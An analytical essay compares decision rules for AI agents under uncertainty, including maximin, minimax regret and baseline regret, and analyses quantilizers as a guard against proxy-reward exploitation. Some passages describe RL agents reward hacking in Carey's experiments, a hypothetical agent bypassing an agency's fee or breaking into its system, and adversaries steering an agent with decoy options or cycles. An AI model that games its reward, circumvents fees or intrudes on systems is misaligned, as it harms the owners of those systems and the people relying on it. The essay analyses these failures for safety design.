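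An agent can avoid the conflict by committing to a whole policy at the start, but it must then take an action that its rule now rejects. The other remedy is to make the set rectangular, so that it contains every combination of an allowed probability for the observation with an allowed distribution for what follows each observation. Worst-case reasoning one step at a time then gives the same answer as worst-case reasoning about the whole plan.

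In the urn, the chance of "not yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance of red given "not yellow". Their product is always 1/3, because 30 of the 90 balls are red. A rectangular set lets the two vary independently, so the chance of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1. The lowest chance of winning is now 1/3 for red or yellow and 0 for black or yellow, both before and after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, so the agent no longer changes its mind. But it now ignores how many balls are red, which makes it so pessimistic that it gives a value of zero to a bet that wins two times in three.

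Minimax regret can produce the same conflict. In one of Savage's examples, Peter is sure that 55% of voters supported a measure and Paul is sure that 55% opposed it. They must place a joint bet on the majority after seeing a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Minimax regret has them agree in advance to bet on whichever side wins the sample, since each thinks there is only about a 0.0008 chance that it will mislead them. After the count, one of them will think a freak accident has occurred and want to break the agreement. Savage considered this a serious objection, especially where nobody had consulted the people supposedly bound by the agreement.

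### Mixing the worst case with the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. It scores an option by t times its lowest value plus 1 − t times its highest, where t is a degree of pessimism between 0 and 1. In the database example, acting scores 10 − 110t, so the agent acts if t is below 1/11. A little optimism is enough to make evidence matter. With the 99% test, the ladder's owner prefers following the test to throwing the ladder away if t is below about 0.96.

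The mixture has the same weakness that minimax regret had with the jackpot. If acting gains a million in world G, an agent with t = 0.99 gives acting a score of 9,901 and acts, although B is as dangerous as before. A designer also has to choose t, and it is hard to say what evidence would help them choose it.

The Hurwicz rule formally adds less than it seems to, because maximin over a smaller set of distributions would select the same option. Suppose the rule puts weight t on the worst case and selects option a, and let P* be the distribution under which a does best. Now shrink the set by replacing each distribution P with the blend tP + (1 − t)P*. On the new set, the lowest expected value of a equals its old Hurwicz score. Any other option's lowest value is at most its own Hurwicz score, because P* need not be the best case for that option. Since a has the highest Hurwicz score, maximin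 over the new set also selects a.

If t = 0.05 and the original set contains every q from 0 to 1, the shrunken set contains every q from 0 to 0.05, and an agent using maximin over it acts. Work on infra-Bayesian learning, which starts from maximin over sets of distributions, shows that softening the rule can be equivalent to narrowing the set. But P* depends on the agent's values and available options, so a designer couldn't determine the shrunken set from evidence about the world alone.

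### How the rule performs in tests

Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020) had decision rules compete in simulated games in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*. Each round used a random symmetric game with 2 to 15 actions and payoffs from 0 to either 50 or 100, and a random set of two, three or seven probability distributions over the opponent's move. All players shared the set and differed only in their rule. One rule averaged the distributions and maximised expected value, one used maximin over the set, and two minimised regret in slightly different ways. The study did ten runs of 10,000 games for each of 42 combinations of settings.

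In a typical run with three actions and seven distributions, the expected-value player averaged 32.36 against a regret-minimising opponent, the two regret players 32.23 and the maximin player 31.79. The study concludes that maximin seems always to be at a disadvantage, which holds against expected value, but maximin was not always last. With only two distributions in the set, it had the lowest average throughout, though the gap was statistically significant only in two-action games. With seven distributions and many actions, maximin beat the regret rule that compares an action with the best action under each distribution, and the difference was sometimes significant. That regret rule came second in decisions without an opponent when the true distribution lay within the range of the set.

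The design favours expected value because it scores the rules by average payoff, the average of a randomly drawn set is a reasonable guess, and no payoff is catastrophic. The results suggest that maximin wastes value in ordinary decisions, but they don't show how it compares when one mistake would outweigh thousands of ordinary gains.

*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) compares the two rules mathematically. It studies a learner that predicts m quantities from p measured features. The learner fits its predictor to one dataset and must then use it on another, which an adversary may have shifted by up to a distance ε. One method minimises the largest prediction error over all such shifts, which is maximin value stated in terms of losses. Another minimises the largest regret, which is the learner's error minus the error of the best linear predictor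 for the shifted data.

Nietert and Kuhn score both methods by their worst regret on the new data, which favors the regret method. Its worst regret is proportional to κε², where κ measures how sensitive the problem is to small shifts, and no method can improve on that rate. When κ is at least 2 and there are at least as many features as quantities to predict, the worst-case-error method is worse by a factor proportional to √m, where m is the number of quantities. For a hundred quantities, that factor is on the order of ten. The two methods do equally well, up to a constant factor, when the shift is small enough or when the unpredictable part of the data is concentrated in a few directions, which is always the case when there is only one quantity to predict.

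The cause is the same as for the bad coin forecasts. Random noise spread over many quantities adds the same amount to every predictor's error, so it cancels out of regret. But it still affects which predictor has the smallest worst-case error, and in the hard cases it pushes the learner towards an inflated coefficient that does badly on the new data.

In simulations with 20 to 400 dimensions, the regret of the worst-case-error method grew roughly with the square root of the dimension, while the regret of the minimax regret method stayed about level. Regret also stayed about level for a much simpler method, an ordinary fit with a penalty for large coefficients, so a designer may be able to get the benefit of minimax regret without computing it. When the learner guarded against shifts far larger than the real one, an ordinary fit with no protection did better than all three robust methods.

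## What are the objections to judging policies by worst-case regret?

Maximin value scores each option by itself, but regret compares an option with the best one available, so an option's regret can change when the set of options changes. This is called menu dependence. Lecture slides from cemmap, a British econometrics centre, credit the objection to Herman Chernoff, who raised it in 1954. Suppose an agent must choose outright between options a and b, and then a third option, c, becomes available.

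| Option | Value in world 1 | Value in world 2 | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 10 | – | 8 |

Without c, minimax regret selects a. Adding c raises the best value in world 2 from 4 to 10, so a's regret there becomes 10 and the agent switches to b. It switches even though it does not choose c and c does not change the value of a or b. Maximin ranks b above a with or without c, because b's lowest value is 2 and a's is 0.

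One could defend the switch by saying that c shows the agent can gain 10 in world 2, which makes a look like a worse mistake. But b gains only 4 of that 10. In this example, an agent that can randomise does better by taking a with probability 0.3 and c otherwise, which averages 2.4 in world 1 and 7 in world 2, more than b gives in either world.

### An agent that gains abilities

Randomising does not remove the problem in general. In the fee-guarded database example, acting yields 10 in world G and −100 in world B, and the null action yields 0 in both. Suppose the agent now learns how to break into the agency's whole system, which would yield 105 in G and −10,000 in B. Minimax regret will not select the break-in, but having the option raises the null action's largest regret from 10 to 105. The largest regret from acting stays at 100, so an agent that cannot randomise now acts. An agent that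 can randomise raises its probability of acting from 9% to about 95%, so gaining an ability it never uses has made it reckless with one it already had.

Developers who test a regret-minimising agent with a few tools cannot assume that it will rank the same actions the same way once it has more. Taking tools away can also change its choices. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimises regret over a set of probability distributions and is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. No single ranking of the actions can describe such a player, whereas one ranking is always enough to describe a player who uses maxmin expected utility.

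Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the unique best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make minimax regret select it. The extra option does even better in that scenario and very badly in every other scenario.

### Can someone exploit the agent?

Anyone who controls some of the options can try to manipulate a choice made by minimax regret, because adding an option that is then rejected can change which others are chosen. Britain's National Grid has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly decisions about which network reinforcements to start, and Anderson and Zachary worry that firms could game such a process. In one of their examples, a planner considers three projects whose costs simply add up. Minimax regret would approve projects X and Y if they were the only options, but when project Z is added, it approves only Y. An AI agent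 that takes its options from websites or other agents is open to the same kind of manipulation.

A manipulator's decoy changes the regrets only if it beats every existing option in some world, so a designer can closely examine any new option that would do far better than the others under one hypothesis. Anderson and Zachary also consider comparing each option with the median of the available results instead of the best. One extreme option has less influence on a median, and their manipulation result does not hold for the median version.

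A second kind of exploitation uses a cycle. Suppose options x, y and z have values (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) in three worlds. If only x and y are available, x falls short by at most 1 and y by at most 2, so minimax regret selects x. By the same reasoning, it selects y over z and z over x. An agent that holds y would therefore pay a small fee to swap it for x, a second to swap x for z, and a third to swap z for the y it started with.

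The trick works only if the agent treats each offer as a separate choice. If it foresees the offers and applies minimax regret once, to whole policies, it will not pay for the round trip, because keeping y is better by three fees in every world. But an agent on the open internet often will not foresee the offers.

### What each rule keeps and gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a research memorandum from the RAND Corporation, studied decision rules through axioms. Maximin and minimax regret share six of them, which Puppe and Schlag list:

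- the rule ranks all options consistently (ordering);
- names of options and worlds don't matter (symmetry);
- an option that is better in every world ranks higher (domination);
- small changes in values do not cause jumps in the ranking (continuity);
- listing the same world twice changes nothing (column duplication);
- a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either (convexity).

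The rules differ on two further axioms. Maximin satisfies row adjunction, which requires that adding an option never change the ranking of the others, but minimax regret does not. Column linearity requires that adding a constant to every value in one world leave the ranking of the options unchanged. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom and maximin does not, as the examples with 200 added in world B showed. *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides from TU Delft, calls column linearity "bonus invariance" because a bonus or penalty that arrives whatever one does should not affect the decision.

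If the ranges of possible values in different worlds overlap, no rule can satisfy the six shared axioms, row adjunction and Independence (the principle about overrides). This follows from a theorem by Puppe and Schlag, who replace column linearity with Independence. They show that maximin is the only rule that satisfies the six axioms, row adjunction and a weak form of Independence, and maximin fails full Independence.

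The other option is to give up one of the shared axioms. The TU Delft lecturer favours giving every world equal probability and maximising expected value, which satisfies both row adjunction and bonus invariance. But this rule violates column duplication, because if a designer lists world B twice, its probability rises from one half to two thirds. The lecturer considers that axiom unimportant in his field, but it matters more for an agent whose hypotheses come from a program that may describe the same world in many ways.

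Minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of row adjunction, in which the new option is not the unique best in any world. According to Anderson and Zachary, this is one of eight axioms from which Joerg Stoye derived minimax regret in 2011. They also show that menu dependence does not come from looking at the worst case. With at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and ignores irrelevant options is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) uses menu dependence to identify ambiguity. On this view, a decision-maker whose choices depend on irrelevant options lacks a single probability distribution.

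In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) consider an agent with a fixed list of actions and a policy that assigns an action to each set of worlds the agent might consider possible. They prove that some table of values makes the policy a maximin policy if and only if some table makes it a minimax-regret policy. An observer who sees only the agent's choices, and doesn't know its values, may therefore be unable to tell which rule it uses. This result is compatible with the points above, because the list of actions never changes and the two tables may differ.

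Their result also reveals a weakness in both rules, which ignore how many hypotheses count against an action. If an agent takes an action when the possible worlds are U, and takes the same action when they are W, it must also take that action when the possible worlds are those in U and W combined. In their example, Alex likes only Swiss chocolate. He eats an unlabelled bar when it could be Swiss or American, and also when it could be Swiss or French. He must then eat it when it could be from any of the three countries, and the same holds for any number of countries.

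### Does minimax regret give up protection?

Another objection is that an agent using minimax regret may be poorly protected when things go badly. Kurtz and van Parys show this in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) with a planner who must place a hub to serve customers. The planner's loss is the average squared distance from the hub to the customers. The planner predicts where the customers will be, but the prediction may be wrong by up to some amount.

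For a given distribution of customers, the cost is the squared distance from the hub to the customers' average location, plus a term for how spread out they are. The spread term cancels out of regret, as the coin's randomness did in the forecasting example, so minimax regret puts the hub at the centre of all the possible average locations. If customers could be anywhere, that centre is the predicted average, so the planner chooses the same hub as one who simply trusts the prediction and gets no extra protection.

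If customers can be only in certain places, the result can be worse. In one instance that Kurtz and van Parys worked out, the minimax-regret hub had a higher cost than the trusting planner's hub both when the prediction was exactly right and in the worst case, however large an error they allowed for. They explain that minimax regret can sacrifice performance in the predicted and worst scenarios to do better in favourable ones, as happened with the jackpot in world G.

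They propose comparing worst cases instead. For each possible size of error, they take the decision's worst-case cost and subtract the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve. Their method keeps this gap small for all error sizes at once. The subtraction matters only because the planner does not know how large the error will be. If the size were known, the subtracted number would be a constant, and minimising the gap would be the same as maximin.

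In *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, Al Taha and Bitar (2025) describe a similar trade-off for controllers, which steer a physical system despite random disturbances. They say that minimising worst-case expected regret can give less conservative controllers with more balanced performance, though possibly at a higher worst-case expected cost. They measure regret against a controller that knows every future disturbance, an unusually demanding benchmark that no available policy could match.

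In *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster*, Sanabria (2026) defends using regret for decisions such as where to station ambulances. A storm slows every route whatever the plan, so a planner who minimises the worst-case total can make the same mistake as the maximin agent that took the drastic action for the sake of world D.

| Cost | State 1 | State 2 | Worst-case cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
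| Plan A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Plan B | 1 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| Plan A, with 1,000 added in state 1 | 1,002 | 1 | 1,002 | 1 |
| Plan B, with 1,000 added in state 1 | 1,001 | 101 | 1,001 | 100 |

The added cost makes the worst-case planner switch from A to B, which saves 1 in state 1 but risks 100 in state 2. Sanabria proves that a large enough shared cost can make such a planner choose as if one distribution were certainly true, and that the resulting increase in regret has no upper limit. Some practical evidence comes from emergency services during the storm Ida. The regret-based plan moved units towards the New York boroughs where the storm raised demand, and it cost less than a plan based on past averages. However, this evidence covers only one storm and doesn't include a comparison with maximin.

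Kurtz, van Parys and Sanabria describe the same property. In the hub problem, too, regret leaves out a cost that no decision could have avoided under the true distribution. As with the 200 added in world B, the choice between the rules depends on whether the values already reflect how bad each outcome is. If they do, there is no reason to count the bad world twice, and Sanabria's argument is convincing. If they are only distances or dollars, an agent using minimax regret may protect people too little where they need it most.

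### What the agent does with new evidence

Savage's example of Peter and Paul showed that people who follow minimax regret may later want to break their agreement. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) points out a more basic difficulty, which is that it is unclear what either minimax regret or maximin recommends once the evidence has arrived. Minimax regret is equivalent to considering every possible prior distribution over the hypotheses. If the evidence could have occurred under every hypothesis, updating all these priors gives back the full set, so the agent has learned nothing.

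Suppose a test tells the agent in the database example whether it is in G or B, and is right 99% of the time. An agent that uses minimax regret to plan in advance will act with probability 0.92 if the test indicates G, and never if it indicates B. Its largest regret is then about 0.92. An agent that waits for the result and then applies the rule to G and B will act with probability 1/11 whatever the result.

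Sticking to the advance plan therefore seems better, but it is hard to justify afterwards by the agent's beliefs. Lim and Park prove that the planned action is the one an expected-value maximiser would choose if it had started from the "least favourable" prior, the one an adversary would pick. In the example, this prior gives G a probability of 10/11 without a test but only about 9% with one. Nobody would change their opinion of an agency's wishes that much just because a test became available.

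Lim and Park suggest asking the decision-maker for less than a full prior. An economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme may not have a probability for every possible state of the world, but may have a good idea of what studies of such programmes usually find. If the economist has probabilities for the possible results and a rule for acting on each one, they can plan backwards from the final choice and will have no reason to deviate from the plan later.

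Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, keep the worst-case comparison but let evidence change how much each hypothesis counts. Their example is a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which is too many. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, while going back is worth 0 either way. The robot can also open the box, which lowers its payoff by 4,999 but shows how many are broken. The largest regret is 10,000 for continuing or going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks.

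Now a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is much more likely if only one is broken than if ten are, but updating each hypothesis separately does not take that into account. The "one broken" hypothesis still implies one broken cupcake and the "ten broken" hypothesis still implies ten. The same would be true if the first 990 were intact.

Halpern and Leung weight each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the highest probability of the evidence under any hypothesis. They multiply each regret by the weight of its hypothesis. The report about the first 100 cupcakes has a probability of 0.9 if one is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weights are 1 and about 0.39. The largest weighted regret is now about 3,900 for continuing and still 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues.

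If one fixed process generates the observations, the weights of the wrong hypotheses shrink towards zero and the rule approaches expected-value maximisation. Halpern and Leung warn that these weights are unsuitable if the process changes from one observation to the next. The weights also reintroduce something like a prior. In the database example, an agent that starts with equal weights and must choose outright will act once the evidence is more than ten times as likely under G as under B. An expected-value maximiser that started with equal probabilities would use the same threshold. Menu dependence also remains, because each regret still depends on the best available option.

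### Measuring from the worst option instead

Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, compare each option with the worst one available, whereas regret compares it with the best. An option's safety in a world is its value minus the value of the worst option there, and their rule selects the option whose lowest safety across worlds is highest. They compare it to hunters running from a bear, each of whom needs only to stay ahead of the slowest.

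Maximin safety was proposed partly to explain a known pattern in human choices. In one experiment, 36% of people chose a good pen over $6. When the experimenters also offered an ugly pen, 46% of a second group chose the good one. An inferior option like the ugly pen cannot affect the choice under minimax regret, because it never raises the best value. It can affect the choice under maximin safety, because it can lower the worst value. Puppe and Schlag, who call the rule "maximin joy", show how it mirrors minimax regret.

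| Change to the decision | Maximin value | Minimax regret | Maximin safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an option that is not the unique best in any world | Same ranking | Same ranking | Ranking can change |
| Add an option that is not the unique worst in any world | Same ranking | Ranking can change | Same ranking |
| Add a constant to all values in one world | Ranking can change | Same ranking | Same ranking |

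Despite its name, maximin safety is a poor rule for a cautious agent. In the database example, acting is the worst option in B and the null action is the worst in G, so both have a minimum safety of 0. If the agent can randomise, it acts with probability 10/11. If it also has a worse way of acting, which yields 0 in G and −1,000 in B, the safety of the original way in B rises to 900, and the agent acts that way every time.

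### A fixed comparator

Regret and safety are menu-dependent because they measure a policy against the best and the worst available values, respectively, and these can change when the menu changes. The simplest fix is baseline regret, which compares every policy with a fixed reference policy π₀, so new options cannot change the scores of old ones. Adding a constant to every value in one world also leaves the scores unchanged, because the value of π₀ shifts by the same amount. However, baseline regret gives up Milnor's symmetry axiom, because it treats one policy differently from the rest.

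The baseline policy always has a baseline regret of zero, so an agent that minimises its largest baseline regret will leave the baseline only for a policy that is at least as good in every world. In the first example, each of a, b and c is chosen when it is the baseline. In the database example, with the null action as baseline, the agent will not give up even 1 to ask which world it is in, just like an agent using maximin. If the baseline is past behaviour and the agent has been going around the fee, it will continue, because stopping would give up 10 in world G.

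A designer can avoid some of this by fixing a benchmark value for each world instead of a single benchmark policy. Suppose the benchmarks are the best values from the original menu, 10 in G and 0 in B. Learning how to break into the agency's system no longer makes the agent act, because the null action still falls short by only 10. Asking the question falls short by 1 in each world, so the agent asks. But someone must still decide which policies count towards the benchmarks, and when a harmless new ability is good enough to justify raising them.

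## Which of the two rules does a quantilizer follow?

A quantilizer draws its actions from a reference policy, whereas baseline regret uses such a policy to score the agent's actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises. The designer supplies a base distribution, γ, which gives each action a probability, for instance the chance that a person in the agent's position would take it. The agent ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer takes a random action from the top 10%. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximiser of the proxy reward, restricted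 to actions that have some probability under γ.

In the database example, suppose that one in 10,000 people who need the agency's data bypasses the fee. Bypassing it may well have the highest proxy reward, because it delivers the data for free. A maximiser would then do it every time, but a 0.1-quantilizer would do it at most once in 1,000 times.

The general guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. The quantilizer drops the low-ranked actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by at most 1/q. Its probability Q(a) of taking an action is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

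Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof doesn't depend on what the cost is, so the guarantee also covers harms nobody has thought of.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher proxy reward. Suppose a strategy keeps the expected cost within 1/q times the base level for every possible cost function. It cannot take any action a with probability above γ(a)/q, because a cost that fell on that action alone would then exceed the cost limit. It gets the highest proxy reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as γ(a)/q allows until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

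### A game against a hidden cost

To choose q, the designer needs some idea of how large the hidden cost could be. An action's true value is its proxy reward minus its hidden cost, and the hypothesis set contains every cost function whose average under the base distribution is at most k. An adversary sees the agent's policy and picks the cost function from this set that lowers the policy's expected value most. Against a q-quantilizer, the adversary puts the whole cost on actions in the top fraction q, which makes the expected cost k/q. The agent may also decline to act, for a value of 0. The maximin value rule chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value in this game.

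Suppose that the proxy reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. The top fraction q then has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q. With k = 0.005 it takes these values:

| q | Average proxy reward | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
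| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | about −4 |

The guarantee is highest when q/2 equals k/q, so q = √(2k), which is 0.1 here. No other kind of policy can guarantee more than 0.90 either, because the adversary could give each action in the top tenth a cost equal to the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds 0.9. This cost averages 0.05 over the top tenth and 0.005 overall, which is within the limit, and it leaves no action worth more than 0.9.

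The hidden cost could also come from a single disaster. An action with a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution could have a hidden cost of 5,000, which again averages 0.005. If this action has the highest proxy reward, a maximiser takes it every time. The 0.1-quantilizer takes it once in 100,000 times, for an expected cost of 0.05. The rule limits only the average cost, so whether the quantilizer is reckless depends on whether its designers regard a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster as negligible.

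As k grows, the best q rises and the guarantee, 1 − √(2k), shrinks. The guarantee reaches zero at k = 0.5, where q is 1. For larger k, even imitating the base distribution guarantees only 0.5 − k, which is negative, so the agent declines to act. Acting with some probability would not help, since it would reduce the expected loss without turning it into a gain.

### The same choice under minimax regret

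Maximin value and minimax regret make the same choice if the best achievable value is the same under every hypothesis. Here it differs slightly, because the cost spread over the top tenth lowers it from 1 to 0.9. But a policy's largest regret depends only on the hypothesis that is worst for it, and the adversary can cause the full loss without lowering the best achievable value.

If no single action carries more than a tiny share of the base distribution, the adversary can put the whole cost on a few rare actions whose probability the agent has raised the most. The agent's expected loss is as large as before, but an informed comparator, which knows which actions are costly, takes a different action with a proxy reward close to 1. The largest regret of any policy is therefore 1 minus its guaranteed value, up to a negligible error. Both rules then select the 0.1-quantilizer, whose largest regret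 is 0.10.

The two rules also decline to act at the same point. Declining has a regret of 1 when a harmless action with proxy reward 1 exists, and imitating the base distribution has a maximum regret of 0.5 + k, which is above 1 once k exceeds 0.5. The rules agree here because an excellent, harmless action exists even when another action would be a disaster, so the best achievable value is the same in every world. In the original database example, the best achievable value differed between the two worlds, so the rules differed once the agent could randomise.

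*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses the same fact to prove a regret bound for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states, so that a worthless state can look excellent. The agent explores, picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. The regret bound comes from a maximin calculation. It is 1 minus the lowest true reward this could yield, since an informed policy earns at most 1 per step. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt and high rewards are reasonably common, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. An agent that maximises the observed reward can have a regret close to 1 under similar conditions.

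The equivalence fails when there are few actions. Suppose the base distribution contains only two equally likely actions, with proxy rewards 1 and 0, and k is 0.75. The better action could then have a hidden cost of up to 1.5, so a maximin agent declines to act. If the hidden cost is 1.5, the informed comparator can do no better than decline, and the best achievable value drops from 1 to 0. An agent using minimax regret therefore takes the better action with probability 2/3 and otherwise declines. Its regret is then 1/3 whether the action has no hidden cost or the full 1.5.

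### When the proxy leaves out something good

So far the hidden part of the reward could only be a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also considers hidden benefits. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the hidden reward must average at least −k over them. The idea is that a teacher who forgets to mention something important will usually still show it when doing the task. Carey then asks which policy has the best guaranteed value, which is the maximin question again. For the example with k = 0.005, the theorems give the following answers.

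| Limits on the hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Never above 0.1 | Quantilizer with q ≈ 0.46 | about 0.64 |
| Never below −0.3, no upper limit | Maximise the proxy reward | 0.70 |
| No limits | Imitate the demonstrations | 0.495 |

Allowing a small hidden benefit lowers the guarantee because the benefits of common actions can offset a larger harm. If most of what people do has a hidden benefit of 0.1, a few rare actions can be terrible while the average stays above −k. With no limits on hidden harms and benefits, an adversary can make any departure from the demonstrations arbitrarily bad by assigning an enormous harm to something the agent does more often than the demonstrators and an equally large benefit to something it does less often.

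Minimax regret can't rank policies when hidden benefits have no upper limit. An informed comparator could gain any amount from an action that the agent does not always take, so every policy's largest regret is unlimited. Maximin still gives an answer in these cases. They matter in practice because an agent with broad freedom to act may set off long chains of consequences, good and bad, that neither the proxy nor the demonstrations capture. A designer could more plausibly rule out large hidden benefits in a narrow task, where they can list most of what they want and worry mainly about side effects.

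### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks in which the proxy reward differs from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. Humans made 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the attempts with the highest proxy rewards.

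Reinforcement-learning agents trained on the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in each task.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, and those with a larger q were about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse. So the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks holds for the proxy maximisers but not for imitation. The Video Pinball result is the most awkward for the theory, because Video Pinball was the only task in which the hidden reward could never be positive and the guarantee applied.

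One possible reason is a lack of data. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer has about 38 attempts to learn from in Hopper, but only about four in Video Pinball. Carey also notes that a trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer, and that it is trained on samples from the base distribution instead of the distribution itself. The guarantee doesn't cover the errors from either.

### Choosing q and the base distribution

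If an agent can only get a high proxy reward by causing serious hidden harm, no choice of q will make a quantilizer useful, and the designer needs a better proxy. Even when that isn't the case, q can be too large, so that the agent mostly takes mediocre actions, or too small, so that nearly all the actions it might take are harmful.

In the example, if the true k is 0.005 but the designer believes it is a hundred times smaller, the formula gives q = 0.01 and the real guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.495. A designer who overestimates k by almost a hundred times will set q close to 1, with about the same result, and one who overestimates it by more will have an agent that does nothing. The two mistakes look very different in testing, because lowering q raises the proxy reward each time, while the hidden cost may not appear until a rare disaster happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this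 setting is tempting to adjust, since performance seems to improve until a failure that may be sudden.

*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. If half of the agency's customers get around the fee, a quantilizer based on their behaviour may get around it every time. Simple randomness cannot replace a carefully chosen distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives an example where one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that occasionally acts at random will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while one that picks at random between the two high-reward states will end up in the good one half the time.

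A quantilizer might also build a more powerful agent that maximises the proxy reward. MIRI argues that the quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unusual under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization in the agents it builds. Both points seem right. The guarantee makes a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as likely as its base distribution to hand its task to a maximiser. That is reassuring if people almost never do this, but much less so if the base distribution describes software engineers who deploy such agents as part of their job.

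### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers one choice, and it can fail badly if the agent quantilizes each of many choices separately. Suppose a 0.5-quantilizer makes 20 small edits to a program, choosing each from the better half of what an engineer might write. Engineers would make 20 such edits in a row about one time in a million, while the quantilizer does so every time. If such edits are harmless individually but together open a security hole, the expected harm is about a million times the base level instead of at most twice. Quantilizing the whole sequence restores the factor of two, but the agent would then have to compare complete plans.

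The problem disappears if the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of separate costs for each step. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, studies Markov decision processes in which the hidden cost is a penalty attached to each state. A reference policy takes the place of the base distribution, and the penalty has a limited average over the states that this policy visits. The "quantilal" policy is the one with the highest guaranteed value. It maximises

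average proxy reward − η × (largest visit ratio),

where η plays the part of k, and the visit ratio of a state is how often the agent visits it divided by how often the reference policy does. In the single-choice game this ratio was 1/q, so the formula is the maximin guarantee again.

The quantilal policy can no longer be described simply as a choice from the top few per cent, and it may need to randomise. But when rewards lose value at a constant rate over time, the agent can use the same rule in a given state at every step. Kosoy proved that an exact solution takes only polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the number of states and actions grows. Finding a quantilal policy is not fundamentally harder than finding an optimal one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides some experimental support for counting states instead of actions. It found in five environments that penalties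 based on the states an agent visits consistently prevented reward hacking better than penalties based on its actions.

The assumption of additive costs is still strong. It excludes the security hole, where the harm comes from the combination of edits rather than any single edit.

### Best-of-n sampling

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but language-model developers widely use a closely related method called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a second model, called a reward model, scores each answer by its predicted quality, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

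Best-of-n can pick an answer only if it is among the n samples, so it picks any given answer with at most n times the base model's probability. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times the base level, as it is for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Best-of-n is a little less efficient, because it picks a mediocre answer whenever all the other samples are worse. In the example with k = 0.005, its guarantee is n/(n + 1) − 0.005n, which peaks at about 0.86 when n = 13, compared with 0.90 for the best quantilizer.

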